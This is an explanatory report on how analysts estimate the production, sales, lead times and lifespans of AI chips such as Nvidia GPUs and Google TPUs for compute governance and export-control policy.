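# Estimating the lifecycle of AI chips for compute governance

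## What an AI chip's life consists of and why governments estimate it

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Training produces a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer a user's request. Both consist largely of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, and an AI chip does many of these operations at once. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), which descend from chips for drawing images on a screen. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, more narrowly for the array operations used in deep learning, the method behind most current AI.

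Governments have begun to steer AI by regulating the chips it runs on, an approach called compute governance ("compute" means computing power). The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have proposed rules that would go much further. Anyone who writes or enforces such rules needs to know how many chips exist, where they are and how long they will keep working. The companies that have this information publish little of it, so analysts make estimates from revenue, factory output, satellite images of data centers and criminal indictments.

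### The stages of a chip's life

A chip's life starts with design. Engineers decide what the chip must do, work out the logic of its circuits, and use specialized software to turn that logic into a physical layout. They design for one factory process, following rules the factory gives them in advance. They also simulate the circuit at length, because an error in finished silicon is hard to repair. They then send the finished files to the factory, a step called tape-out.

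Fabrication comes next and takes hundreds of steps. *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) compares the photomask, which holds the pattern for one layer of the chip, to a stencil. The factory coats a thin disc of silicon (a wafer) with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through the mask, etches away the material that the pattern leaves bare, and repeats this with other materials and masks.

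Packaging typically happens at a different facility. Machines there cut the wafer into separate chips, test them, and join the good ones to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in the same package. The finished package goes through "burn-in", a test at extreme temperatures and voltages that catches weak units before they reach a customer. Manufacturers then mount the package on a board and install the board in a server.

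A chip can be sold before it is installed, but people who count chips often have to treat the two events as one. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) warns that its figures for AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, cover chips the company has produced and sold, some of which may not yet be running in a data center. A server needs a rack, network cables, cooling and a lot of electricity. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, says that expensive chips sit in warehouses when the grid cannot supply enough power.

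Once in use, a chip may train models, serve them to users, or do one and then the other. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) describes how older chips no longer used for training can still handle inference for years. A chip is retired when its operator eventually takes it out of service, though it may still work. The owner may sell it, move it to less demanding work, or shred it. Only destruction or irreparable failure removes a chip from the world's supply, so a regulator whose records stop at retirement loses track of chips that someone else can still use.

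### Why hardware gives governments a hold on AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the case for governing AI through its hardware, claiming that compute matters a great deal for what AI can do and that governments can regulate compute.

They argue that compute matters because of scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's performance on its training task improves smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). A developer who wants the most capable model at a given time therefore needs many chips, and the compute used to train a model roughly indicates what it may be able to do. The indication is rough because, as they acknowledge, scaling laws predict performance on the training task better than particular skills.

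The claim that governments can regulate compute rests on four properties. Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in large buildings with conspicuous power and cooling equipment. Access to chips is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off other users, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip occupied by one task is unavailable for others. Computing power is quantifiable, because one can count chips and read their speed and memory from the specifications. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips.

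The argument rests largely on how compute differs from the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Skilled people are hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may direct them. Sastry and colleagues rate only compute "high" on all four properties; they rate data and algorithms "low" on detectability, and talent "low" on quantifiability.

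Proponents of compute governance concede several objections. An operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what runs in it. Developers might spread training over many sites, better algorithms might reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and some narrow but dangerous models may need little compute. Once a model's weights (its learned parameters) are public, people can run copies on a small number of chips that no inspector would notice. These objections are serious for anyone who hopes to stop every harmful use of AI by controlling hardware, but they do less to weaken the narrower claim that training at the largest scale takes a large number of physical objects that somebody made, sold and installed.

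Another difficulty is that chips are easy to count on site, but governments mostly aren't there, so chips may go uncounted. Excludability is similarly limited. A chip's owner can shut out a user directly, but a government has to work through many owners and middlemen to shut out a country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compiles indictments and press investigations, concludes that substantial quantities of chips have gone to China in violation of US rules, although prosecutors have yet to prove many of the allegations in court.

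The companies with the records have little reason to volunteer them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to add up China's chips from public evidence. For that piece, the newsletter asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves firms headquartered in China, and none gave a figure. ChinaTalk argues that without a credible number, any verdict on whether export controls work is based on hunches. A chip registry, which Sastry and colleagues list among their policy ideas, would replace some of the guessing with records, but until one exists, governments have to rely on estimates.

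### Stock, flow and the H100-equivalent

A stock is a quantity at a given date, and a flow is a quantity per period. The stock in service is the number of chips installed and working on, say, the last day of the year. Shipments are a flow, and so are failures and retirements. The two kinds of quantity fit together in a simple sum:

stock at the end = stock at the start + chips installed − chips failed − chips retired

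Suppose a country begins the year with 1,000 chips in service. During the year, operators install 400 more, 30 chips fail, and operators retire another 120 that still work. The year ends with 1,000 + 400 − 30 − 120 = 1,250 chips in service. If suppliers shipped 500 chips that year, the other 100 have not yet been installed, so they don't count toward the stock in service. Resale complicates the calculation for a single country or company because it moves chips from one stock to another without changing the world total.

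Published figures are mostly flows, such as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which Epoch AI tracks. Analysts often estimate the stock by adding up past shipments, without subtracting chips that have failed or been retired. You et al. do not model failures or retirements, for simplicity, and ChinaTalk makes no allowance for chips that have burned out. The resulting error is small while most chips are young, but it grows as they age.

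Adding up chips of different generations also requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the chip Nvidia released in 2022. A chip's value in H100e is its peak speed divided by that of an H100. Speed here means "dense" operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases counts 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, as 126 H100e, or 0.315 H100e each. A report that 400 chips went missing would therefore represent more than three times as much computing power if the chips were H100s rather than A100s.

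The unit measures only processing speed. A processor can't work on data until the data reaches it, so its output also depends on how much memory is in the package, how quickly that memory supplies data, and how quickly chips pass results to one another.

Two chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market show how much this can matter. The H800 had roughly the arithmetic speed of an H100 but slower networking, and Nvidia produced it because the US rules of October 2022 restricted chips partly by their network bandwidth. ChinaTalk follows the definition and counts one H800 as one H100e, which overstates the H800 by ignoring its slower networking. The same method understates the H20, a later design. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, a sister chip of the H100, but its memory bandwidth is unusually high, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably more powerful than an H100 for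 inference. A thousand H20s would count as roughly 150 H100e but might serve more users than a thousand H100s.

Chips also rarely reach their peak speed. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts, explains that ten chips do less than ten times the work of one because they spend part of their time exchanging data. For some chips, even the peak speed is partly assumed. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has published no 8-bit speed for its Ascend 910C, so You and colleagues assume it is about twice the 16-bit speed. Given these limits, the H100e is useful for comparing training capacity but much less useful for estimating how many users a country's chips could serve.

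### Three lifetimes

Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts vary widely, in large part because people mean different things by "lasts."

A chip's physical life lasts until it breaks. Chips from one batch fail at different ages, so physical life is best described by a survival curve, which plots the share of chips still working against age. A chip's service life lasts until its owner stops using it. That decision is largely financial, because owners have reason to replace a working chip once they could earn more by using its power and space for a newer one.

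A chip design's frontier lifespan is the period in which it is used to train the largest models. Epoch AI measures this from the design's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it, and counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The frontier lifespan applies to the design as a whole, so individual chips can still be used for inference or smaller training runs after it ends. The measure slightly overestimates the lifespan because developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it.

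Company accounts also use an accounting life, the period over which a firm spreads the cost of a server. A longer accounting life lowers the cost recorded each year and raises reported profit. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused big technology companies of stretching it, and the research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears were overstated (Fortune, 2025). *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* reports both worries about rapid replacement and a statement from around the same time by Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, that GPUs the company had shipped years earlier were still running at full utilization.

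Kress and Burry could both be right. Kress's remark shows that some old chips still work and are still in use. It doesn't show how many others from the same batches have failed or whether the surviving chips earn enough to justify their owners' accounting, and it has no bearing on frontier training. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) is more careful. In it, one expert gives a longer figure for physical life than for economic life, and the computer scientist David Bader gives separate figures for training and inference.

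Kshirsagar (2025), in *AI Chip Lifespans*, also distinguishes the accounting loss of value from the economic one. Yet in Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*, he cites wear and tear together with technological obsolescence as the reason to doubt the cloud companies' assumption about chip life. An accountant can reasonably group the two, since both reduce what a chip will earn. A government has to separate them because an obsolete chip, unlike a worn-out one, can keep computing for whoever buys it next.

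### What policymakers want to know

Governments estimate the lifecycle of AI chips to work out how many chips exist, who has them, how soon a new rule would affect them, and how long the existing chips would stay useful if supply stopped.

The number of chips refers to the stock at a given time, which shipments alone cannot determine. "Who has them" is ambiguous, because a company in one country may own a chip located in a second and rent it over the internet to a customer in a third. ChinaTalk includes such remote access in its total for China, but a count of chips on Chinese soil would leave it out.

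How soon a rule on new chips covers most chips in service depends on how quickly chips enter and leave service. Suppose a government required every new chip to carry a feature that reports its location. In the illustration above, if all the failures and retirements fell on older chips, 400 of the 1,250 chips in service at the end of the first year (32%) would have the feature. The rest of the stock would comply only as owners replaced chips at the end of their service life, which may come long before the chips break.

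If supply stops, owners who cannot buy replacements have a strong reason to keep old chips running. Estimates based on past retirement patterns would then overstate how fast the stock shrinks, and the chips' physical lifespan would be a better guide to how long the computing power lasts. Whether the chips remain good enough for frontier training depends on who else has lost supply. A country under embargo would fall behind rivals that still buy new designs, even if none of its own chips failed. If production halted worldwide, no newer designs would displace the old chips, which could remain at the frontier for longer than any frontier lifespan on record.

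## From chip design to a working server: stages and lead times

A rule on new chips has no effect until chips built under it reach customers. That delay depends on the lead time of each stage, which is the time from its start to its completion. The public evidence on lead times consists of industry averages, a few company statements and assumptions in analysts' models.

### Design and test silicon

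Design covers the architecture (how much arithmetic the chip should do, how much memory it needs and how it connects to other chips) and the detailed circuits and layout. Nvidia and AMD design their own chips, while Google works with Broadcom on its TPUs and Amazon gets help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Three companies hold 74% of the market for chip design software, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints.

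Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, covering both architecture and detailed design. They base this on conversations with people who know the process, and they compare it with the gaps between Google's first four TPU generations, which were 27, 15 and 15 months. The gaps are only a loose check on design time because a company can work on two generations at once.

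After tape-out, the factory makes the photomasks and a small first batch of chips, called test silicon. The designer's engineers test these chips at different voltages and temperatures and run real software on them. Test wafers go through the same steps as production wafers, so this stage takes at least one full pass through fabrication and packaging, or about five months by the figures below. An error that requires new masks means another pass. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75% ran late. A software vendor sponsored the survey, and it covered many kinds of chips, so its figures can't be taken as rates for AI chips, but they suggest that it is optimistic to plan on a flawless first batch.

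### From wafer to server

TSMC processes the wafers for nearly all leading AI chips. Wang quotes Semiconductor Industry Association figures from 2021, now five years old, that put processing time at about 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. AI chips use the advanced processes.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components dataset assumes 10 weeks between the completion of a logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. Elsewhere, Epoch AI has placed logic fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment. The two figures may be consistent, since a wafer spends months in the factory and the lag depends on which point in fabrication it is measured from. However, an analyst who confuses them can put a chip in the wrong quarter.

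Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM by stacking memory dies and wiring them together vertically. Packaging cannot start without the HBM. Epoch AI assumes that memory goes into a package about 8 weeks before the sale, with a range of 8 to 16 weeks. This excludes the time spent making the memory. Buyers order well before then if they fear a shortage.

Packaging happens mostly at TSMC. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks. Machines then mount the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a process called CoWoS. CoWoS packaging, final assembly and final tests take about 8 more weeks, and Epoch AI's range for the packaging lag is 6 to 10 weeks. TSMC's factory in Arizona has to fly its wafers to Taiwan for packaging, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*.

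Those 8 weeks may be too short for the newest chips. Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 generation, reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, Hopper, and the next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

Server makers such as Supermicro then build the packages into servers, and data center operators install them. Epoch AI's lags end at the sale, and its dataset excludes servers, networking, cooling and power. The time these last steps take depends as much on the data center as on the chip. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS* relays a report that Nvidia changed its design for racks of 72 Blackwell processors several times because of overheating. Estimating when chips start running, rather than when they are sold, requires an allowance for these steps, and the size of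 that allowance is largely a guess.

### Blackwell from design to delivery

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and planned to launch the first products in the second half of that year. I-Connect007's *Demand for NVIDIA's Blackwell Platform Expected to Boost TSMC's CoWoS Total Capacity* reported a forecast that significant volumes would come only in the last quarter of 2024 or the first quarter of 2025, because Blackwell needed a more complex version of CoWoS. At least one Blackwell server had been delivered by 5 March 2025, when TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* described a processor taken from a Supermicro server.

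The earlier dates must be inferred by counting backward. In the table, volume deliveries start on 1 January 2025, the middle of the forecast window. The tape-out date is based on the assumption that Nvidia had packaged samples when it announced the product.

| Date | Event | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 or earlier | Design begins | Inferred |
| Mid-October 2023 or earlier | Tape-out | Inferred |
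| March 2024 | Announcement | Public |
| June to July 2024 | Wafers for the first volume deliveries enter the factory | Inferred |
| Late October 2024 | TSMC completes those wafers | Inferred |
| Early November 2024 | CoWoS packaging begins | Inferred |
| Around January 2025 | Volume deliveries begin | Inferred from a public forecast |
| 5 March 2025 | Analysts describe a B200 from a delivered server | Public |

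If volume deliveries began in late March, the inferred production dates would be about three months later. Epoch AI notes that packaging yields for Blackwell started low and that a mask change had fixed them by late 2024, so some early wafers probably produced fewer good chips than planned.

By these dates, volume delivery came about nine months after the announcement and at least 27 months after design began. A regulator who first learns of a chip from its announcement is therefore too late to change the silicon without delaying the chip.

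### How packaging and memory limit output

Lead times determine when chips arrive, and factory capacity limits how many. For packaging, the ceiling is

chips per year = wafers per month × 12 × packages per wafer × packaging yield

where yield is the share of packages that pass their tests. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on trade reports: 35,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. A straight line between the midpoints gives 645,000 wafers for 2025.

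The B200, the standard Blackwell processor, sits on an interposer of up to 2,831 square millimeters, according to 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors*. About 16 squares of that size fit in straight rows on a 300-millimeter wafer. Epoch AI uses a yield range of 65% to 95% to estimate the B200's cost. The calculation below uses 90% as the central value because yields improved during 2025. It is illustrative and treats every CoWoS wafer as if it carried B200s.

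| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoWoS wafers in 2025 | 600,000 | 645,000 | 690,000 |
| Packages per wafer | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Packaging yield | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| B200-size chips | 5.5 million | 9.3 million | 11.8 million |

The high figure is more than twice the low one. The three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the true error is probably smaller, but yield alone can change the result by more than a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 59% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, which would make its share of the central figure about 5.4 million chips. Epoch AI's cost model uses 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell shipments. The two numbers are reasonably consistent, given that Nvidia was also still packaging Hopper chips, but this is weak confirmation because the 59% itself comes from estimates of Nvidia's chip sales.

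Memory supply also limits how many chips can be made. Micron put the 2025 HBM market at about $35 billion, which buys roughly 2.3 billion gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. A B200 has 192 gigabytes, so this is enough for 12.2 million B200s, or 10.9 million after the same 10% packaging loss. Its successor, the B300, has 288 gigabytes, which lowers the limit to 7.3 million after packaging loss. With prices between $14 and $17 per gigabyte and the yield range above, the B300 limit ranges from 4.6 to 8.2 million.

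On the central values, packaging is the tighter limit for the B200 and memory is the tighter limit for the B300. This agrees with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which finds that the bottleneck moved from packaging to memory during 2025. In the last quarter of that year, the four big American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took 97% of the world's HBM by value. They used only about a tenth of advanced logic wafers, and could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phone and PC chips.

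Memory delays can also limit output of a new chip generation, even as packaging capacity grows. The investment firm KeyBanc expected Nvidia's packaging supply to grow 76% in 2026, but cut its forecast for Rubin from 2.0 to 1.5 million chips because of delays in the next type of HBM. These figures come from Rallies' *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*, a weak source whose headline attributes the cut to Nvidia rather than KeyBanc.

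Forecasts of packaging capacity disagree even more than the 2025 estimates. For the end of 2026, DIGITIMES once projected 88,000 wafers a month at TSMC, and TecnoAndroid later reported 130,000. Morgan Stanley put Nvidia's needs for all of 2026 at 595,000 wafers (cited in SemiMedia, *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026*, 2025), UBS at 678,000 (cited in Zuhair, *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*), and a DIGITIMES report at 800,000 to 850,000 (cited in Zuhair, *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*). Part of the spread reflects changing plans, but no public record shows who was right.

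Packaging capacity changes slowly. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment. A government could therefore learn most of what it needs to know about maximum packaging capacity over the following six months from TSMC's equipment orders.

### What the main suppliers could reveal

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the latest chips, as the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* explains. Its delivery records would give early evidence of where advanced chip factories can exist, because these factories take years to build. ASML publishes its total machine sales but not a full breakdown by customer. Even complete records would be a poor basis for estimating the number of AI chips, because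 most advanced wafers go into other products.

TSMC has about 90% of advanced packaging, and its order books would show how many wafers it processed for each design, how many packages passed their tests and where it sent them. It keeps each customer's orders confidential, along with its prices, yields and packaging capacity, but it publishes quarterly revenue for each generation of its manufacturing process. Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers by dividing that revenue by an assumed price per wafer, such as $20,000 at 3 nanometers. Its results for 2025 were 4% to 13% above those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, which is close agreement by the standards of this field.

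Memory makers' sales could provide an independent check on TSMC's figures. Each B200 needs eight HBM stacks, so the number of B200s built can't exceed one-eighth of the stacks sold for them. Public disclosure is patchy. SK Hynix has given HBM's share of its memory revenue for some quarters (40% in late 2024), and Micron has reported passing $1 billion of HBM revenue in a quarter. Epoch AI builds its quarterly totals mainly from those two companies' disclosures and outside estimates of their market shares, and it trusts its annual totals more than its figures for any single quarter. It counts Samsung's sales mostly as part of the remainder.

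Governments have started asking for some of these records. Deloitte expects that packaging companies will have to name the site where they join HBM to logic and the country they ship to. Records from Taiwan would cover most but not all AI chip packaging. An analyst quoted in I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore's Law Slows* expects Taiwan's share to stay near 70% by 2030, despite new competition. The same analyst's 90% figure for 2024 leaves out HBM assembly, so the two are not comparable.

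### China's domestic production

Evidence on Chinese production is thinner at every stage. Analysts can start from audited revenue when making estimates for TSMC, but for Chinese factories they have market shares, technical judgments and traces of imports. The OECD cites an estimate that Huawei had 28% of China's AI accelerator market in 2025, against 54% for Nvidia, but analysts can't tell from a market share how many usable dies a factory gets from each wafer.

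Chinese manufacturers lack EUV machines, so they print fine patterns by exposing the wafer several times with older equipment, which Deloitte describes as much slower and more expensive. Deloitte estimates that China is probably at least four to five years behind, based on when American and Taiwanese factories reached comparable processes. This comparison gives some indication of the chips' quality but very little of how many are made.

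The most useful figure is SemiAnalysis's estimate that Samsung exported about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before American export controls closed that route. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, according to Epoch AI. As an illustration, 7 million stacks would be enough for 1.75 million of these chips if all the stacks went into them without losses. Earlier stockpiles, smuggled memory and Chinese-made HBM would raise the total, while packaging failures and chips with more memory would lower it.

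In Epoch AI's totals, the four American designers accounted for 64% of the world's HBM by value in late 2024 and 85% in the next quarter, after the controls began. The timing fits Chinese stockpiling, but the remaining share also includes other buyers, unsold inventory and error, so it doesn't directly measure Chinese production.

### When a newly required feature could reach customers

Suppose that on 7 October 2026 a government required a new hardware feature and a company began designing a chip that includes it. One pass through the factory takes 22 to 34 weeks, with 14 to 20 weeks to make the wafer and another 8 to 14 until the chip is ready for sale. The company needs one pass to make test samples and another for volume production, plus a third if the samples have a serious error.

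| Step | Test silicon works | One error, slow factory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 52 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Test silicon | 22 weeks | 34 weeks |
| Corrected test silicon | none | 34 weeks |
| Volume production | 22 weeks | 34 weeks |
| First sales | August 2028 | September 2029 |

Both columns use the minimum design time and exclude the time to test the samples and install the servers, so August 2028 is close to the earliest plausible date for a feature that needs a new design. If engineers could immediately add the feature to a design that was ready for tape-out, the two factory passes would still delay first sales until August 2027. A feature that needs only new software on existing circuits could arrive much sooner because it wouldn't require those factory passes.

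Better design tools might shorten the wait somewhat. In scenarios that Wang labels hypothetical, AI tools cut the time for a complete chip project by 14% to 50% over the next three to five years. Most of that saving comes from design and verification. Even in his most optimistic scenario, fabrication and assembly take only 9% less time.

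## Estimating how many AI chips have been produced and sold

Factory capacity sets a ceiling on the number of AI chips. To estimate how many chips customers have bought, analysts usually start from company accounts. Epoch AI maintains the most complete public dataset of estimated sales, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer. These companies disclose different information, so almost every one needs its own estimation method.

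The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cover delivered chips, whether or not they have been installed. Somewhat more chips have been produced than delivered, because Nvidia and AMD hold finished chips that they have not yet booked as revenue. To estimate how much memory and packaging the industry consumes, Epoch AI adjusts the sales figures for changes in these inventories.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

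Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and splits it into compute and networking. The model, as it stood in July 2026, ignores networking (cables, switches and the like) and starts from compute, which has made up 80% to 85% of the total in recent years. Compute still includes some software and cloud rental income, about $2 billion in 2024 against roughly $100 billion overall, so the model counts only 95% to 99% of it as hardware. It then divides the hardware revenue among chip models, and divides each model's portion by an average price:

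chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of sales ÷ average price

The shares come mainly from statements by Nvidia's executives to investors. In the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, for example, Blackwell brought in $11 billion, or about 297,000 chips at $37,000 each. Around 71% of that quarter fell in calendar 2024, so if Nvidia sold the chips at a constant rate, it sold about 212,000 of them in the last three months of 2024. Epoch AI estimates 201,000 for those months, with a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000. Subtracting a few percent for software and cloud income brings the rough figure closer to Epoch AI's.

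Prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia doesn't publish them. Press and analyst reports sometimes give the price of a chip alone and sometimes that of a complete server, and by one estimate an eight-chip H100 server sells for 38% more than its chips alone. Most of that premium goes to other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI therefore adds only a small amount to its chip prices to account for servers. For the H100 and H200 combined, it uses an average price per chip of $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025.

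An error in the price changes the count roughly in proportion. An error in the product mix can distort the estimate more, because chips differ in computing power per dollar. For example, $1 billion buys about 36,000 H100s at $28,000 each, or about 83,000 H20s at $12,000. The H20s are more than twice as many chips but add up to only 12,500 H100e, about a third of the computing power. An analyst who had the correct revenue but assigned it to the wrong chip would therefore get both the chip count and the computing power badly wrong.

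The model also simplifies the list of products by grouping the H200 with the H100, despite the H200's larger memory, and the B100 with the B200. It assumes that no L40s, a lower-grade data center chip, were sold, so it attributes L40 revenue to H100s and overcounts them.

### Four million Hoppers or five

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion, excluding sales to China. That is an average of $25,000 per chip. Both of Huang's figures look rounded, but they are the best direct evidence of an average price for any Nvidia AI chip.

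Huang's total of $100 billion doesn't fit Nvidia's accounts very well. Multiplying compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share of sales in each period gives about $126 billion. At $30,000 a chip, that is 4.2 million chips, close to Huang's 4 million. At the $25,000 a chip that Huang's figures imply, it is 5 million, too many to round down to 4 million. Epoch AI therefore prefers a price near $30,000.

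The extra $26 billion could include revenue from server parts, software and L40 chips, though L40s can account for only part of it, since one analyst forecast just $2 billion to $3 billion in L40 sales for 2023. Some revenue from the older A100 or from Blackwell could also have been wrongly assigned to Hopper, although Nvidia's comments on the split between generations are fairly specific. Huang may also have rounded a larger number down to $100 billion. This uncertainty affects the unit count less than the revenue, because any non-chip revenue left in the total also raises the effective price per chip, so the two errors largely cancel.

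### Checking the model against Nvidia's counts

Huang's statement also gave a figure for Blackwell, and both counts ran through October 2025:

| Chip generation | Nvidia's count | Model's count | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8% high |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% low |

The Hopper estimate's agreement with Nvidia's figure is a weaker test of the model than it seems, because Epoch AI adjusted its price assumptions to fit that figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 its analysts found a bug that had applied higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's, so they raised their price assumptions, and the two changes together left the total almost unchanged. The Blackwell gap is a better guide to how far off the model may be for a generation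 whose sales Nvidia has not yet disclosed.

Moving revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would reduce both gaps but would not close the Blackwell one. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $8.4 billion at $28,000 each, which would buy roughly 215,000 Blackwells, less than half of the shortfall. A lower average Blackwell price could explain the rest. The model's 2.54 million Blackwells cost about $100 billion at the dataset's prices, so 3 million chips for the same money would have cost about $33,000 each. That is the bottom of the $33,000 to $42,000 range that Epoch AI uses for the B200 in Nvidia's combined systems, and below its range for the more expensive B300. A larger share of standalone B200s, or of the weaker B100, would lower the average price.

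Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap, because the model's 2.54 million packages contain about 5 million dies, and Huang's slide gave a figure equivalent to 6 million. The slide listed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, with a note in small print that Blackwell has two GPUs per chip, meaning that he had counted the two silicon dies inside each package separately. Under this convention, a rack that Nvidia sells as having 72 GPUs has 144. The figure to compare with other estimates is therefore 3 million packages.

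Counting dies as packages causes a much larger error than any discussed so far. A B200 package contains two dies and counts as about 2.5 H100e, so treating 6 million dies as 6 million packages would add about 7.5 million H100e that don't exist. That is half of the 15 million H100e that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* found for cumulative global sales.

### Google's TPUs

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, so the estimate starts from the revenue of its supplier, Broadcom. Broadcom turns Google's architecture into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. It reports AI chip revenue each quarter, and its executives have said that custom processors make up about 65% to 70% of this and networking the rest. Custom processor revenue for Broadcom's 2024 fiscal year was therefore about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main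 customer, disclosed spending $987 million with Broadcom that year, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025 the same approach gives about $12 billion, but nobody disclosed the other customers' spending, so Google's share of roughly 90% is an extrapolation.

With no published TPU price, Epoch AI builds one from the cost of the parts: the logic die, the HBM, the CoWoS packaging and the board and assembly. Then it adds Broadcom's profit:

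price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v7, released in late 2025, costs $4,600 to $5,500 to produce. At a cost of $5,000, the price would be $10,000 with a 50% margin and about $14,300 with a 65% margin. Both margins are plausible, and the higher one implies 30% fewer chips for the same revenue. The median estimate is $12,000, and outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000.

The evidence for the mix of TPU versions is even weaker, since it comes largely from conversations with people who know the industry. In January 2026, expert feedback led Epoch AI to assume that Google switches more quickly from one version to the next. According to Epoch AI, this and smaller changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their total cost by 3%, but their computing power by 36%. Broadcom's revenue had constrained estimates of how much Google spent, but provided almost no information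 about which chips it bought.

Estimating TPU shipments from Broadcom's revenue will probably become less reliable. Broadcom earned $16.7 billion from AI chips in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If custom processors still made up 65% of that and cost $12,000 each, Broadcom would have sold about 900,000 of them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts TPU shipments for the third quarter at about 800,000, which is compatible if most of those processors were TPUs, although the two quarters may not cover the same months. But Broadcom has also started shipping a chip for OpenAI, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and each new customer makes it harder to work out how much of the revenue comes from TPUs. Broadcom and Google have also agreed to sell TPUs directly to other companies, such as Anthropic, so the number of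 TPUs sold will no longer equal the number Google bought.

### Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon

Indirect estimates can be badly wrong, as Amazon's case shows. At the end of January 2026, the dataset listed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, Amazon's main AI chip at the time, for 2024 and 2025 combined. Epoch AI noted in its table that it was relatively confident the true number was above 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI adopted the lower figure in March.

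Much of the earlier evidence came from Project Rainier, a group of data centers where Amazon runs Trainium chips for Anthropic. Satellite images and company statements suggested about 1 million chips at two sites by the end of 2025. To estimate the total, the analysts guessed what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips those sites held (70% to 85%) and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used (60% to 90%). A model with these inputs estimated 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure fell just inside the lower end. If the site counts were right, Amazon's figure implies that the two sites held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, while the midpoints of the two guesses imply 58%. The site counts may therefore have been roughly correct and the guessed shares too low.

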